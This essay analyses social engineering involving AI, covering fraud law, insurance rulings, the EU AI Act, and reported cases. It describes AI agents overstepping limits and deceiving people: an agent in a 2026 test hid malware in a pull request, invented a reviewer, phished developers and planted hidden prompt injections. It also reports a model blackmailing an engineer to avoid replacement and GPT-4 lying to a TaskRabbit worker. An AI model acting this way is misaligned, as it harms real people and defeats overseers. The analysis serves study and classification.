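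The rule was less settled than the minister's statement suggests. In *Holmes v Governor of Brixton Prison* (2004), a man fought extradition to Germany, where he was accused of misusing other people's passwords. The judges said that a 1973 case often cited for the rule did not establish it, and that in any case the man's alleged scheme had deceived people as well as a machine.

Human gatekeepers caused a similar difficulty. The bank still paid a shop that accepted a payment card from someone with no right to use it, so the shop assistant had little reason to care. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held in two cases that such customers had obtained goods by deception, because the shop would have refused the card if it had known the truth. That reasoning relies on the weaker counterfactual test, which imagines that the customer had confessed, and defence lawyers took advantage of this.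 In *The Fraud Act 2006*, an article on the reform that followed, one of them describes cross-examining shop assistants to show that they had not thought about whether the customer had the right to use the card.

The Fraud Act 2006 avoids both problems because it does not require anyone to be deceived. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending by it to make a gain or to cause someone loss or a risk of loss. The representation can be implied by conduct. It is false if it is untrue or misleading and the person knows that it is, or might be. A literally true but misleading remark, such as the Clorox caller's "I don't have a password", could therefore count as a false representation.

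Under section 2(5), a representation can count even if no human is involved, provided someone submits it to "any system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications". The *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* give the example of entering a number into a chip and PIN machine. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, had thought such a provision unnecessary. The government included it anyway and worded it broadly because it saw no good reason to treat a lie to software differently from a lie in a letter that nobody opens.

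Fraud by false representation is wider than social engineering because the offence is complete once the person makes the representation, whether or not anybody relies on it. But it is also narrower, because the intended gain or loss must be in money or other property. English courts have held that confidential information is not property, so someone who lies to a clerk only out of curiosity about a colleague's file has probably not committed this offence. Phishing for bank details qualifies because the sender wants the money in the account.

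Section 2(5) seems broad enough to cover AI agents. An outsider who tries to steal from the accountant's employer by posing as the accountant to an AI help-desk agent has made a false representation to a system that responds to communications. A court would not have to decide whether the agent believed him. It also would not have to decide whether the chatbot or a bug let the hackers into other people's Instagram accounts, as long as the hackers made a false claim to get something they could sell.

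Prompt injection is harder to fit into the offence. A bare instruction to forward every new password contains no statement of fact, though it may imply something false about who wrote it. If it implies nothing false, prosecutors would have to consider another charge. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Fraud Act 2006*, lists offences under the Computer Misuse Act among the alternatives.

Official reviews have not yet changed this part of the law. A 2012 assessment concluded that the Fraud Act 2006 was working well, and the government's *Post-legislative Assessment of the Fraud Act 2006* (2022) reconsidered whether it could cope with fast-changing technology. The Law Commission's July 2025 discussion paper on AI and the law dealt mainly with who should be responsible for what autonomous systems do, and it proposed no reforms.

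### Computer fraud and social engineering fraud in insurance

English prosecutors no longer have to show whether a lie fooled a person or a machine, but an American company's insurance payment can depend on that distinction. Many companies have insurance against "computer fraud", and some policies cover "social engineering fraud" separately, with a much lower limit. Two court cases about fake emails show how much the policy wording matters.

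The earlier case involved Medidata, a company that provides online services for clinical trials. In September 2014 an accounts employee received an email that seemed to come from the company's president and said that a lawyer would contact her about a secret acquisition. A man claiming to be the lawyer then telephoned and demanded a bank transfer. According to *Medidata Solutions, Inc. v. Federal Insurance Co* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2017), she told him that she needed an email from the president and the approval of two senior colleagues. All three employees soon received an email that seemed to come from the president, and they sent $4,770,226 to the thief.

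The emails were convincing partly because of how Medidata's email system displayed senders. An email carries two sender addresses, like a letter with one return address on the envelope and another on the page inside. The thief's real address was on the envelope, but the president's was on the page. Gmail, which handled the company's email, showed staff only the address on the page, matched it to its list of contacts, and added the president's name and photograph.

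Two days later the thief asked for a second transfer, and one of the senior colleagues noticed a suspicious address in the "Reply To" field. The employee wrote a new email to the president, who said he had requested neither payment. This check worked because it did not use anything the thief had sent.

Medidata's insurer, Federal Insurance, refused to pay. It argued that anyone could send an email to the company's inboxes, so the thief had not entered the computer system without permission, and that Medidata's own employees had made the transfer. The district court ruled for Medidata, and the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed in *Medidata Solutions Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company* (2018). Although Medidata accepted that no hacking had occurred, the appeal judges held that the thief's code had entered the email system and changed how it displayed the sender. They also held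 that the employees' part in the transfer did not break the link between the emails and the loss, because the employees thought they were acting for a senior member of the company. The final award was $5,841,787.37, including interest.

The judges had to distinguish Medidata's case from an earlier one in which healthcare providers billed an insurer for treatment that never took place. The insurer processed the bills by computer, but New York's highest court held that the scheme was not computer fraud under the insurer's own policy, because authorised users had submitted false content. In Medidata's case the thief had falsified the source of the message, though both kinds of lie can be social engineering.

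Other courts have disagreed with the Medidata ruling's approach. The law firm Carlton Fields noted that two other federal appeal courts had refused cover for similar schemes under similar wording. The Medidata ruling was a summary order, so it does not bind later courts.

The second case concerned SJ Computers, which buys and sells computer equipment. In March 2021 a thief sent its purchasing manager fake invoices that seemed to come from an existing supplier but listed a new bank account. The thief then broke into the manager's email and forwarded the invoices to the chief executive, who called the supplier to check the new account, got no answer and left a message. When the payment deadline arrived and nobody had called back, he paid $593,555.

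SJ Computers' policy with Travelers covered up to $100,000 for social engineering fraud and up to $1,000,000 for computer fraud, and a loss could not count as both. The company first claimed for social engineering fraud. After noticing the limits, it argued that the loss was computer fraud instead. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed the case in *SJ Computers, LLC v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America* (2022), describing the company's arguments as "ranging from creative to desperate". The ruling left at least $493,555 of the loss uninsured.

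The court gave several reasons and considered each sufficient. The policy's definition of computer fraud excluded anything an employee entered into a computer in reliance on a fraudulent instruction, as the chief executive had done. Another clause excluded losses from payments based on fraudulent instructions, except under the social engineering cover. The facts also matched the policy's definition of social engineering fraud, in which "a natural person" intentionally misleads an employee by impersonating a supplier, client or colleague.

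SJ Computers replied that breaking into the manager's email was a separate act of computer fraud. The court doubted that one fraud could be split up, and said the break-in alone had cost the company nothing. The company would have kept its money if the chief executive had asked the purchasing manager about the invoices or waited for the supplier to call back.

| | Medidata | SJ Computers |
|---|---|---|
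| Whom the thief impersonated | The president and a lawyer | A supplier and the purchasing manager |
| Hacking | None | The thief broke into an email account |
| Loss | $4,770,226 | $593,555 |
| Policy limit | $5,000,000 | $1,000,000 for computer fraud, $100,000 for social engineering fraud |
| How the court classified the loss | Computer fraud | Social engineering fraud |

Under the working definition, both cases are social engineering, because employees with the power to pay relied on a false identity. The courts, however, were deciding what each policy covered, and their results are seemingly reversed. They found computer fraud in the Medidata case, where the thief hacked nothing, but not in the SJ Computers case, where the thief hacked an email account. Medidata had claimed under clauses on computer fraud, funds transfers and forgery, so its judges did not have to choose between computer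 fraud and social engineering, whereas the policy in the SJ Computers case required that choice.

A company that lets an AI agent pay its invoices might have no cover under the SJ Computers wording if a fake invoice fooled the agent. Nobody would have misled an employee, so the loss might not count as social engineering fraud. The exclusion for payments based on fraudulent instructions doesn't mention employees, so it could still rule out the computer fraud cover. The words "a natural person" raise another problem if an AI agent does the impersonating. A court would probably treat the agent as a tool of whoever set it to work, but an insurer could dispute this if no human had told the agent to pose as anyone.

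### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act bans some kinds of deception by AI systems, whether or not anyone got past a safeguard. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

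The requirement about the decision is a kind of counterfactual test, but it applies to the whole technique, which need not involve a falsehood. A chatbot that uses hidden emotional pressure to persuade a user to stop taking essential medicine could break Article 5 even if everything it said was true. This would not be social engineering, because the user is not guarding anything for anyone else. Conversely, an AI agent that poses as an employee during an authorised test and gets a clerk to reset a password has socially engineered the clerk but caused no significant harm.

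Some cases meet both definitions. The European Commission's guidelines on the prohibited practices, first published in February 2025, give the example of a chatbot that impersonates someone's friend or relative with a synthetic voice in a scam. If the same chatbot called a help desk and got a clerk to hand over the accountant's login, Article 5 could apply to that call too, as long as the harm to the accountant or others was serious enough.

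The Act does not settle how much intent the ban requires. The ban covers techniques that have either the objective or merely the effect of distorting behaviour, which suggests that a regulator need not prove that anyone intended the distortion. But the word "purposefully" suggests that some intent is required, at least for manipulative techniques. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say.

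The Article 5 ban also applies only when an AI system distorts a human decision. It does not apply when a person lies to an AI agent and the agent releases someone's data, however much harm follows. Other laws may apply to the person who lied or to the company that relied on the agent.

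## Which AI behaviour has been social engineering

In the Instagram takeovers and the Claude Code campaign, people tried to get something out of an AI system. The best-known early story about an AI system deceiving a person comes from a test of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

### The TaskRabbit worker

The fullest account is the Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*. The center's researchers told GPT-4 that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. They also told it that opening an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee, required solving a CAPTCHA. Its task was to hire a human to open an account and share the login details.

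The researchers gave GPT-4 an account on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. They also gave it an email address, a phone number, a debit card with $250 on it and a fake name, Mary Brown. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked as it instructed and described the resulting pages to it in text.

GPT-4 offered $20, and a worker opened the account without asking who Mary was. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and proposed passing the puzzle to another copy of itself. A researcher replaced that idea with a statement that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then sent the worker a screenshot and got the answer, but the site responded with another puzzle.

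This time the worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether Mary was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It replied that it was not a robot and had a vision impairment. The worker solved the puzzle, but the CAPTCHA had expired by the time GPT-4 submitted the answer, and the researcher ended the test.

Most people heard a shorter story. In Vice, the journalist Joseph Cox relayed OpenAI's description, which is accurate and ends with the human providing the results, but leaves out the expired puzzle. Gizmodo reversed the roles and had GPT-4 posing as a blind worker on TaskRabbit. *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, a post on the blog thinkingaides, quotes a still looser version from a book by an author named Rivlin, in which the model hired a human to solve CAPTCHAs "and then lied about it". *How the Alignment Research Center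 Maligned GPT-4*, a thinkingaides post by the same blogger, points out that the worker had completed the original task before the question about robots came up.

The worker was probably not the gatekeeper. A CAPTCHA protects a website, and the website's operator decides whom to admit. The worker could solve the puzzle but had no authority over who could log in. A worker who had to check who was asking before helping would come close to being a gatekeeper, but nothing in the record suggests that this worker was applying such a rule.

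The login page fits the role better. It treats solving the puzzle as evidence that a visitor is human, so a borrowed answer creates a false impression, although a human was in fact at the keyboard, typing what GPT-4 told them to. But GPT-4 gave the excuse about eyesight only to the worker, not to the website.

Even if the worker counts as a gatekeeper, the excuse probably wasn't why the worker helped. The worker had already opened the account and solved one puzzle before hearing anything about Mary's eyesight. The worker might have stopped if GPT-4 had ignored the question, but nobody tested that. The episode is therefore weak evidence of social engineering, though it is good evidence that GPT-4 could invent a lie to keep someone helping it.

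### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

A much stronger case came three years later. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In each run, an AI agent had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. According to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 runs took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

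The institute counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only by invitation, took 17 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about one in five, included at least one unsanctioned action, compared with one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. According to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, Mythos 5 searched the public internet for words connected with the fictional network. Chance matches led it to two developers and a piece of free software that had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that the simulated network would install the software's next update, so malicious code in that update would give it access. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack, because it reaches victims through software they already use.

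SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies the software as myNetwork, a project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone can propose a change (a "pull request") to such a project, but only a maintainer can accept it. Mythos 5 opened an account under an invented identity and proposed a fix for a crash. The fix contained a hidden program that would download more malware.

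Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malware and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent denied the charge, then used a second account to pose as an unconnected user who had checked the code and found it safe. According to a summary of the model's reasoning in the institute's diagram of the exchange, the agent planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first, "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated" (Willison, 2026). Demir later told Reuters that he had not realised he was arguing with an AI agent and had begun to doubt himself. But running the code in an isolated environment confirmed his suspicion, and the maintainer closed the request.

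The agent also emailed both developers under invented names and sent five file transfers. Two contained malware, and in the other three the agent urged the maintainer to accept and release the change. The institute could not establish whether anyone opened them.

The maintainer was clearly a gatekeeper, with the power to put code into software that other people install. To get its code accepted, the agent falsely claimed that the change only fixed a crash and that an independent user had checked it. The first claim mattered more, because no honest maintainer would knowingly accept malware, and this one refused after learning what the change contained.

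This was therefore attempted social engineering. One passage in the institute's post misleadingly describes the agent using fake identities to "socially engineer a real maintainer into approving the code". The maintainer never approved the code. Demir believed for a while that the two invented users were real people, but he had no power to accept the change.

### Sorting the 19 actions

The unsanctioned actions also included a lot of ordinary hacking. In a comment on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), a reader listed the seven actions that the institute recorded in the worst run. The agent researched the maintainers, concealed its identity, attempted the supply-chain attack, planted two hidden prompt injections, set up a way to send email and sent spear-phishing messages (deceptive messages written for particular people).

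The prompt injections are harder to classify. The agent hid one in a bug report on another of the developer's projects, where AI coding assistants could read it but people looking at the page could not. The hidden text told assistants to run a script, supposedly to reproduce the bug. The agent also left a message that imitated an automated notice and falsely said the pull request had been approved. If an assistant had acted because it accepted either claim, the attack would have been social engineering as well as prompt injection.

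In another run, Mythos 5 put malicious files where Dependabot, GitHub's automatic updating tool, would process them. According to Gooding, the code ran in at least 53 of GitHub's isolated containers. Dependabot processed the files automatically, without relying on any claim about them. When GitHub suspended the account, the agent posed as a human to appeal the suspension.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) describes the run with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model registered with six internet services, getting past four CAPTCHAs on the way, and exposed a malicious server to the internet. Four runs with Mythos 5 made attack tools reachable from the internet in a similar way.

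| Conduct | False claim | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Malware inside a bug fix, then praise from an invented reviewer | To the maintainer, about the code and who had checked it | Attempted social engineering, with malicious code |
| Emails and file transfers under invented names | To both developers, about the sender and the purpose | Attempted social engineering, some with malicious code |
| Appeal against the suspended account | To GitHub, that a human was appealing | Attempted social engineering |
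| Hidden instructions to coding assistants | To AI systems, about a bug or an approval | Prompt injection, and attempted social engineering if the claim was the means |
| Opening accounts through CAPTCHAs and the anonymity network Tor | To sign-up software, that a human was applying | Fits the wording, but "evading a check" is clearer |
| Malicious files processed by Dependabot | None that mattered | Malicious code |
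| Attack tools and a server exposed to the internet | None | Other hacking |
| Researching the maintainers, and sharing accounts with other agents | None | Other conduct |

Three of the 19 actions were clearly attempts at social engineering under the working definition: the campaign around the pull request, the spear-phishing and the appeal to GitHub. The two prompt injections also count if their false claims were meant to persuade an assistant, which would bring the total to five. These figures are approximate because the institute grouped several steps into each action, and the appeal could be part of a larger action. None of the five seems to have succeeded.

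The agents got past sign-up software by passing as human. But if that counted as social engineering, almost every automated sign-up would too, and the term would mean very little.

### The conditions of the test

The institute urged caution in interpreting the incident. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to measure the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit what they did online, and its instructions included the line "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work".

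Some agents also had the wrong instructions. In the two most serious runs with Mythos 5, the prompt prohibited the intended way into the network, so the task looked impossible by permitted means. But this error cannot explain all the unsanctioned actions, because agents in some other runs took them despite having the instructions they needed.

After reading the prompt, Schneier concluded that the models had found loopholes in their rules rather than broken them. He may be right, but whether an act counts as social engineering depends on the gatekeeper's rules. The maintainer had a reason to keep malware out regardless of what the institute had told the agent. The gap in the instructions does affect how much the people who ran the test are to blame.

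The companies gave Scientific American only brief statements for *AI agents went rogue again*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the conditions did not reflect ordinary use, and an Anthropic spokesperson called for stronger shared standards for test environments. Anthropic was more self-critical in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It attributed this incident and its own earlier ones to poor operational security, but also to "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions.

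Outside experts disagreed about how surprising this was. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, was more worried, because models from several developers had taken routes that nobody had authorised.

Mitchell's remark explains the hacking better than it explains the invented reviewer. The institute had asked for an attack on a simulated network, but nobody had suggested inventing people to mislead a stranger. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, the institute saw this deception as what distinguished the incident from earlier ones, in which agents had attacked systems without deceiving people.

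### Whether the agent thought its targets were real

At one point Mythos 5 reasoned that it was probably 2026 and that GitHub was "genuinely real", but it still treated the developers as part of the exercise. In its first report, the institute described the evidence about what the agent believed as mixed.

In November 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute published a closer study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They edited the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on, adding as many as 16 statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then restarted the agent from the point just before it submitted the malicious code. A program without internet access then simulated everything the agent did.

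With about four of these edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when the researchers asked whether the attack would hurt a real person. But when they let it continue with the task, it kept attacking in all 25 runs, even with all 16 edits. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. The clearly invalid arguments the researchers found all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks, though they had no access to the training.

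None of this changes the classification. A hired tester who calls a help desk under a false name, thinking the clerk is an actor in a drill, is still trying to get a password by deception. The planned timing of the fake review is good evidence that the agent was trying to influence what its readers believed, whatever it thought they were. Its beliefs about them matter more for predicting whether a model would do the same outside a test.

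Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. These figures do not measure social engineering, because an agent can deliver malicious code without deceiving a reviewer. The researchers recorded influencing a human reviewer as a separate stage. Claude Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of runs but reached that stage in only 6%.

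*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that resemble those of human fraud. GPT-6 Astra sometimes returned under a new identity, or offered a harmless improvement before a malicious change. But in 89% of runs in the November study, its reasoning included correct statements that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its behaviour may be a poor guide to what it would do to a real maintainer.

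The low rates for newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret, because those models more often suspected that their behaviour was being tested. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is due to review the July incident. When the November study appeared, the institute was still giving METR the transcripts and access it needed.

### Anthropic's four intrusions

None of the four other intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 appears to have depended on deceiving a person. They happened during hacking exercises in which Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic (2026) assessed three of the incidents in depth and gave a preliminary view of the fourth.

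The case closest to social engineering involved Mythos 5. It found a disposable email service that PyPI, the main public library of Python software, had not blocked, then opened an account and published a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked login details that Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's database. According to Gooding, automated scanners installed the package. A programmer who installed it because of a false description would have been like someone who picks up a flash drive with a misleading label. But a scanner that installs every new package to inspect it does not rely on the description.

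Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, copying user data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic describes all three incidents as unauthorised access and found no attempt to conceal them.

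The clearest false statement in these incidents was in the prompts, which said that Claude had no internet access. This helps explain why the models attacked real systems, but it was a mistake, and nobody was using it to get Claude to release something.

In follow-up tests, Anthropic found that monitors designed to read a model's reasoning and flag dangerous conduct would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's repeated claim to be in a simulation led the monitors to conclude that no real harm was taking place. If such a monitor could block actions, it would be a gatekeeper whose decision depended on a false claim.

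That would be social engineering only if the model had made the claim to get past the monitor. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when questioners told it that no outside observer would see its answers, which gives some reason for suspicion. But the model gave those answers afterwards, and they do not show that it wrote its earlier reasoning for a monitor to read.

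### Blackmail and games

Some other well-known examples of worrying AI behaviour involve pressure or deception but are not social engineering. In tests that Anthropic published in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at an invented company. It read emails saying that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. According to the system card, Anthropic's safety report on the model, Claude threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs in which the replacement supposedly shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave Claude few options besides blackmail and accepting replacement.

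Claude's threat to reveal the affair was coercion, like a blackmailer's threat to publish real photographs, because the affair was real within the story and Claude could have revealed it. If Claude had invented the affair, or posed as a manager to cancel the replacement, the case would have been closer to social engineering.

In games, by contrast, the deception can be real but the rules allow it. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and no promise is binding. In 2022, Meta's AI system Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game in an online Diplomacy league. Park and colleagues describe a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised England that it would help defend those waters.

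Cicero deceived England's player, who lost an advantage. But, as with a poker bluff, the rules entitle every player to gain by deception. The case would be different if Cicero had posed as the organiser to get a player's secret orders before they were revealed.

Park and colleagues also report that, after a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero told another player it had been away because it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The lie had nothing to do with the rules of Diplomacy and could have misled the player about whether they were dealing with a human. It wasn't social engineering, because Cicero wasn't asking for anything.

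### What a sound claim has to state

Anyone claiming that an AI system has socially engineered someone should state who was deceived, what they were deceived about, and what the system was trying to get. It also matters whether a person or the model chose the deception, whether the target was real, and whether the attempt worked.

| Case | Who was deceived, and about what | What the system sought | Who chose the deception | Real target? | Did it work? |
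|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskRabbit | The worker, apparently, about dealing with a woman with poor eyesight | The answer to a CAPTCHA | Researchers supplied the name, GPT-4 the excuse | Yes | The worker answered, but too late |
| myNetwork | Demir, for a time, about two invented users | The maintainer's approval of malicious code | Mythos 5 | Yes | No |
| Simulated maintainers | Characters in a simulation | Approval of malicious code | The model | No | Only within the simulation, if at all |
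| PyPI package | Nobody, as far as Anthropic reports | Access to a target system | Not applicable | Yes | It got into a real database, but without deceiving a person |
| Blackmail test | Nobody within the story | Cancellation of its replacement | Not applicable | No | Not applicable |
| Diplomacy | England's player, about France's plans | An advantage in the game | Cicero | Yes | Yes, within the rules |

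When describing AI social engineering, people most often leave out who chose the deception. When researchers ask a model to write phishing emails for a trial, the results show how well it can deceive, but not whether it would do so unasked. The choice can also be shared. In the TaskRabbit test, a researcher sent GPT-4 back to the worker, but GPT-4 invented the excuse.

The statement "an AI agent socially engineered a developer" gives almost none of this information, and for myNetwork it wrongly implies that the attempt succeeded. It would be accurate to say that during a test in July 2026, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 tried to get a real maintainer to accept malicious code by disguising it as a bug fix and inventing a reviewer. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and the maintainer refused.

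## How statistics, AI tests and safety frameworks count it

When an impostor talks a help desk into resetting a password, different organizations may classify the call differently in their statistics. Verizon would probably record it as pretexting. IBM separates phone phishing from "social engineering" and might count the call under either. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, so if the impostor then redirected a payment, the call might not appear in its figures.

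### Verizon's four figures

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* analyses more than 31,000 security incidents, including over 22,000 breaches, in which data definitely reached someone unauthorised. The report gives four figures that could be read as the share of breaches involving social engineering.

| Figure | What it covers | Share of breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Human element | Any unintentional human contribution | 62% |
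| Social engineering pattern | Breaches that Verizon groups under this heading as a whole | 16% |
| Phishing as the first way in | A message sent without waiting for a conversation | 16% |
| Pretexting as the first way in | A live exchange built on an invented story | 6% |

The "human element" is far too broad a category for counting social engineering. The security company DomainTools breaks down the previous year's figure of 60%. Abuse of login details played a role in 32% of breaches, social actions in 23%, errors in 14% and interaction with malware in 7%. These add up to more than 60% because one breach can involve several of them. The total includes breaches in which nobody was deceived, such as when an employee emails a file to the wrong customer.

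Verizon separates phishing from pretexting mainly by timing. A phisher sends a message and waits, while a pretexter answers the target's objections as they arise, by phone or in an email thread. Both normally depend on a false claim, so under the working definition both are social engineering or attempts at it. The distinction is still useful to a company, because teaching staff to inspect suspicious emails does little to prepare a clerk for a persuasive phone call.

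Attackers first got in through phishing or pretexting in about 22% of breaches, but Verizon's social engineering pattern covers only 16%. This is probably because the pattern describes the whole breach, so Verizon can file a phone call that leads to a ransomware attack under "system intrusion". The 22% is also slightly higher because it is a share of a total that leaves out breaches caused by errors and insider misuse.

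A change of categories can also look like a change in crime. In Verizon's data, the share of breaches that began with abused login details fell from 22% to 13% in a year. But Verizon had just added pretexting to its list of ways a breach can begin, and it calculates that the share would otherwise have been 16%, so the new category accounts for a third of the fall. The 13% may still include some social engineering because, according to SANS's *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity*, Verizon's analysts often can't prove how attackers got the login details.

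Other companies define social engineering differently. Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that 36% of its cases between May 2024 and May 2025 began with social engineering. The team counted fake system prompts and search results that attackers had manipulated to lead people to harmful pages. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports IBM's figures from 602 organisations. Attackers used voice and text-message phishing in 17% of attacks and "social engineering", such as impersonating help-desk staff, in 13%. Someone could therefore cite a reputable source for putting social engineering's share at 13%, 16% or 36%.

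### The FBI's crime types

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime, with losses of $20.877 billion, but gives no total for social engineering. The term appears in the definitions of only two crime types. In business email compromise, fraudsters redirect a company's payments through "social engineering or computer intrusion". In a SIM swap, they get a mobile phone company to move a customer's number to a phone they control.

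Several other crime types involve deception without using the term. The table adds them in two steps.

| Crime types included | Complaints | Losses | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise and SIM swaps | 25,739 | $3.06 billion | 15% |
| The above, plus phishing and spoofing, fake technical support and government impersonation | 297,518 | $6.21 billion | 30% |
| The above, plus romance and other confidence fraud, and investment fraud | 393,661 | $15.79 billion | 76% |

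None of the rows matches the working definition exactly. The first includes payments that criminals redirected purely by hacking. The second is probably the closest, though it also counts phishing attempts that fooled nobody. How well the third fits depends on whether people who hand over their own savings are gatekeepers, the borderline question raised by the grandparent scam. Counting them makes the total losses five times those in the first row.

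Definitions that cover threats would also add extortion, which would increase the complaints in the last row by 23% but the losses by less than 1%.

SIM swaps are closest to the central case, in which an employee with real authority makes a change for an impostor. They account for only 971 complaints and $17 million. The customer who lost the number usually files the complaint and may never learn what the impostor told the phone company.

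The rule of one crime type per complaint affects phishing most. Phishing has the most complaints of any type, 191,561, but an average loss of about $1,100, compared with $123,000 for business email compromise. If a thief uses a phishing email to get the password to a mailbox, then uses the mailbox to redirect a payment, the FBI will probably count the complaint as business email compromise. The low average therefore doesn't show that phishing does little harm.

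Verizon's and the FBI's totals measure different things, so nobody can add them together or use one to check the other. Verizon counts breaches at organisations, using files from almost a hundred contributors, and can record several actions for each breach. The FBI counts complaints, many of them from private individuals, and adds up the money lost. If a chief executive pays a fake invoice, the FBI would count the full loss, but Verizon would class the payment alone as an incident and not a breach, because no data was disclosed. Conversely, an employee who gives a stranger a password may cause a breach that nobody reports to the FBI.

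The FBI also labels complaints that mention artificial intelligence. In 2025 there were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, including $632 million from investment fraud. The label is a poor measure of AI deception. It misses cases because, as the FBI points out, many victims don't know that a machine wrote the messages they received. It would also seem to cover a human fraudster selling shares in an imaginary AI company, since a complaint only has to mention AI. Only 135 complaints about business email compromise, the type most like the help-desk cases, mentioned AI.

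### Clicks and passwords in phishing trials

Controlled trials avoid some of these problems because the researchers know who wrote each email. What they measure varies, however. Someone who receives a phishing email may open it, click on the link, and then type a password into the page that appears. Opening an email gives the sender almost nothing. A click shows that the message was interesting enough to follow up, but some people click because they are suspicious and want to see where the link goes. Only the person who types in the password has released something protected. (A click can be enough if it approves a login or a payment, but trials rarely use links of that kind.)

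The best-known trial, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), divided 101 volunteers into four groups and measured how many in each group clicked. The click rate was 12% for generic phishing emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for those it wrote with some human help.

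The AI system's tie with the human experts matters more than the often-quoted rise from 12% to 54%, because the AI system needed far less human labour. The rise mostly reflects personalisation, since the generic emails contained nothing about the recipient and human experts achieved the same rise. With roughly 25 people in each group, the trial was too small to detect a moderate difference between the AI system and the experts.

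In 2025 Heiding and Lermen published a second trial, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, run with the news agency Reuters. They sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. The paper's summary describes these people as "successfully compromised", which overstates a click. No group received emails written by humans, so the trial doesn't show whether AI-written emails get more clicks than a human fraudster's. The 2024 emails drew on research about each recipient and the later ones did not, so the drop from 54% to 11% doesn't show that older people are more careful.

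In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) used AI models to generate about 18,000 emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people, and compared them with about 4,000 real phishing emails from an industry archive. Human judges found the AI-written emails less suspicious. The archive presumably contains many mass mailings, so personalisation may again explain much of the difference. The researchers responsibly sent no emails to the Instagram users, so the study has no data on clicks or stolen passwords.

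Their analysis does show that a convincing pretext needs little true information. Ten to fifteen posts per person were enough. A typical email named between 17 and 50 people, places, organisations and other specifics, but only one or two came from the recipient's posts, and the model made up most of the rest.

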